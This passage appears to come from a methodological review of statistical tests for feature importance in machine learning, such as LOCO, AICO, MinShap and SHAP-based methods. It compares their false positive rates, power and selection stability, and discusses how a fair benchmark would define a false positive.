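All 33 of LOCO's false positives were also significant at the 1% level. They may reflect chance differences between separately trained networks, since 500,000 rows are enough to detect even trivial differences. If the network with the noise feature is the better one about half the time, the test will reject for about half of the noise features. Those rejections may correctly detect a difference between the two networks that the feature didn't cause. LOCO selected only 2 of 70 in the matching regression experiment, so this doesn't happen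 in every setting.

The experiment is a weak test of power because nearly every method found nearly all the real features. AICO found 76% of them with only 1,000 test rows, but Giesecke and colleagues don't report the other methods' results at that size.

In their simulations, Zheng and Raskutti also measured how much each method's selections overlapped between datasets, with 1 meaning identical selections. In the linear setting, the overlap was 0.98 for MinShap, 0.84 for GCM and 0.71 for LOCO. High overlap does not guarantee accuracy, since the lasso scored 1.00 in two nonlinear settings where its selections were inaccurate.

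*LLpowershap* has the most useful comparison of tests based on SHAP magnitude, but all four SHAP-based methods in it compare features with noise or shuffled outcomes. No published experiment seems to run a Shapley regression, a noise comparison, a masking test and a refitting test on the same data and report false positive rates and power for each. Ewald and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even measures based on prediction error had no extensive benchmarks.

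Such a benchmark would also have to define a false positive. Ewald and colleagues note that the right importance scores can be debatable even in a simulation where the researcher wrote the formula. If the benchmark counted every feature with a non-zero true slope as real, a masking test that rejected C would be wrong. If it counted only features that improve the trained model, the Shapley regression would be wrong instead.
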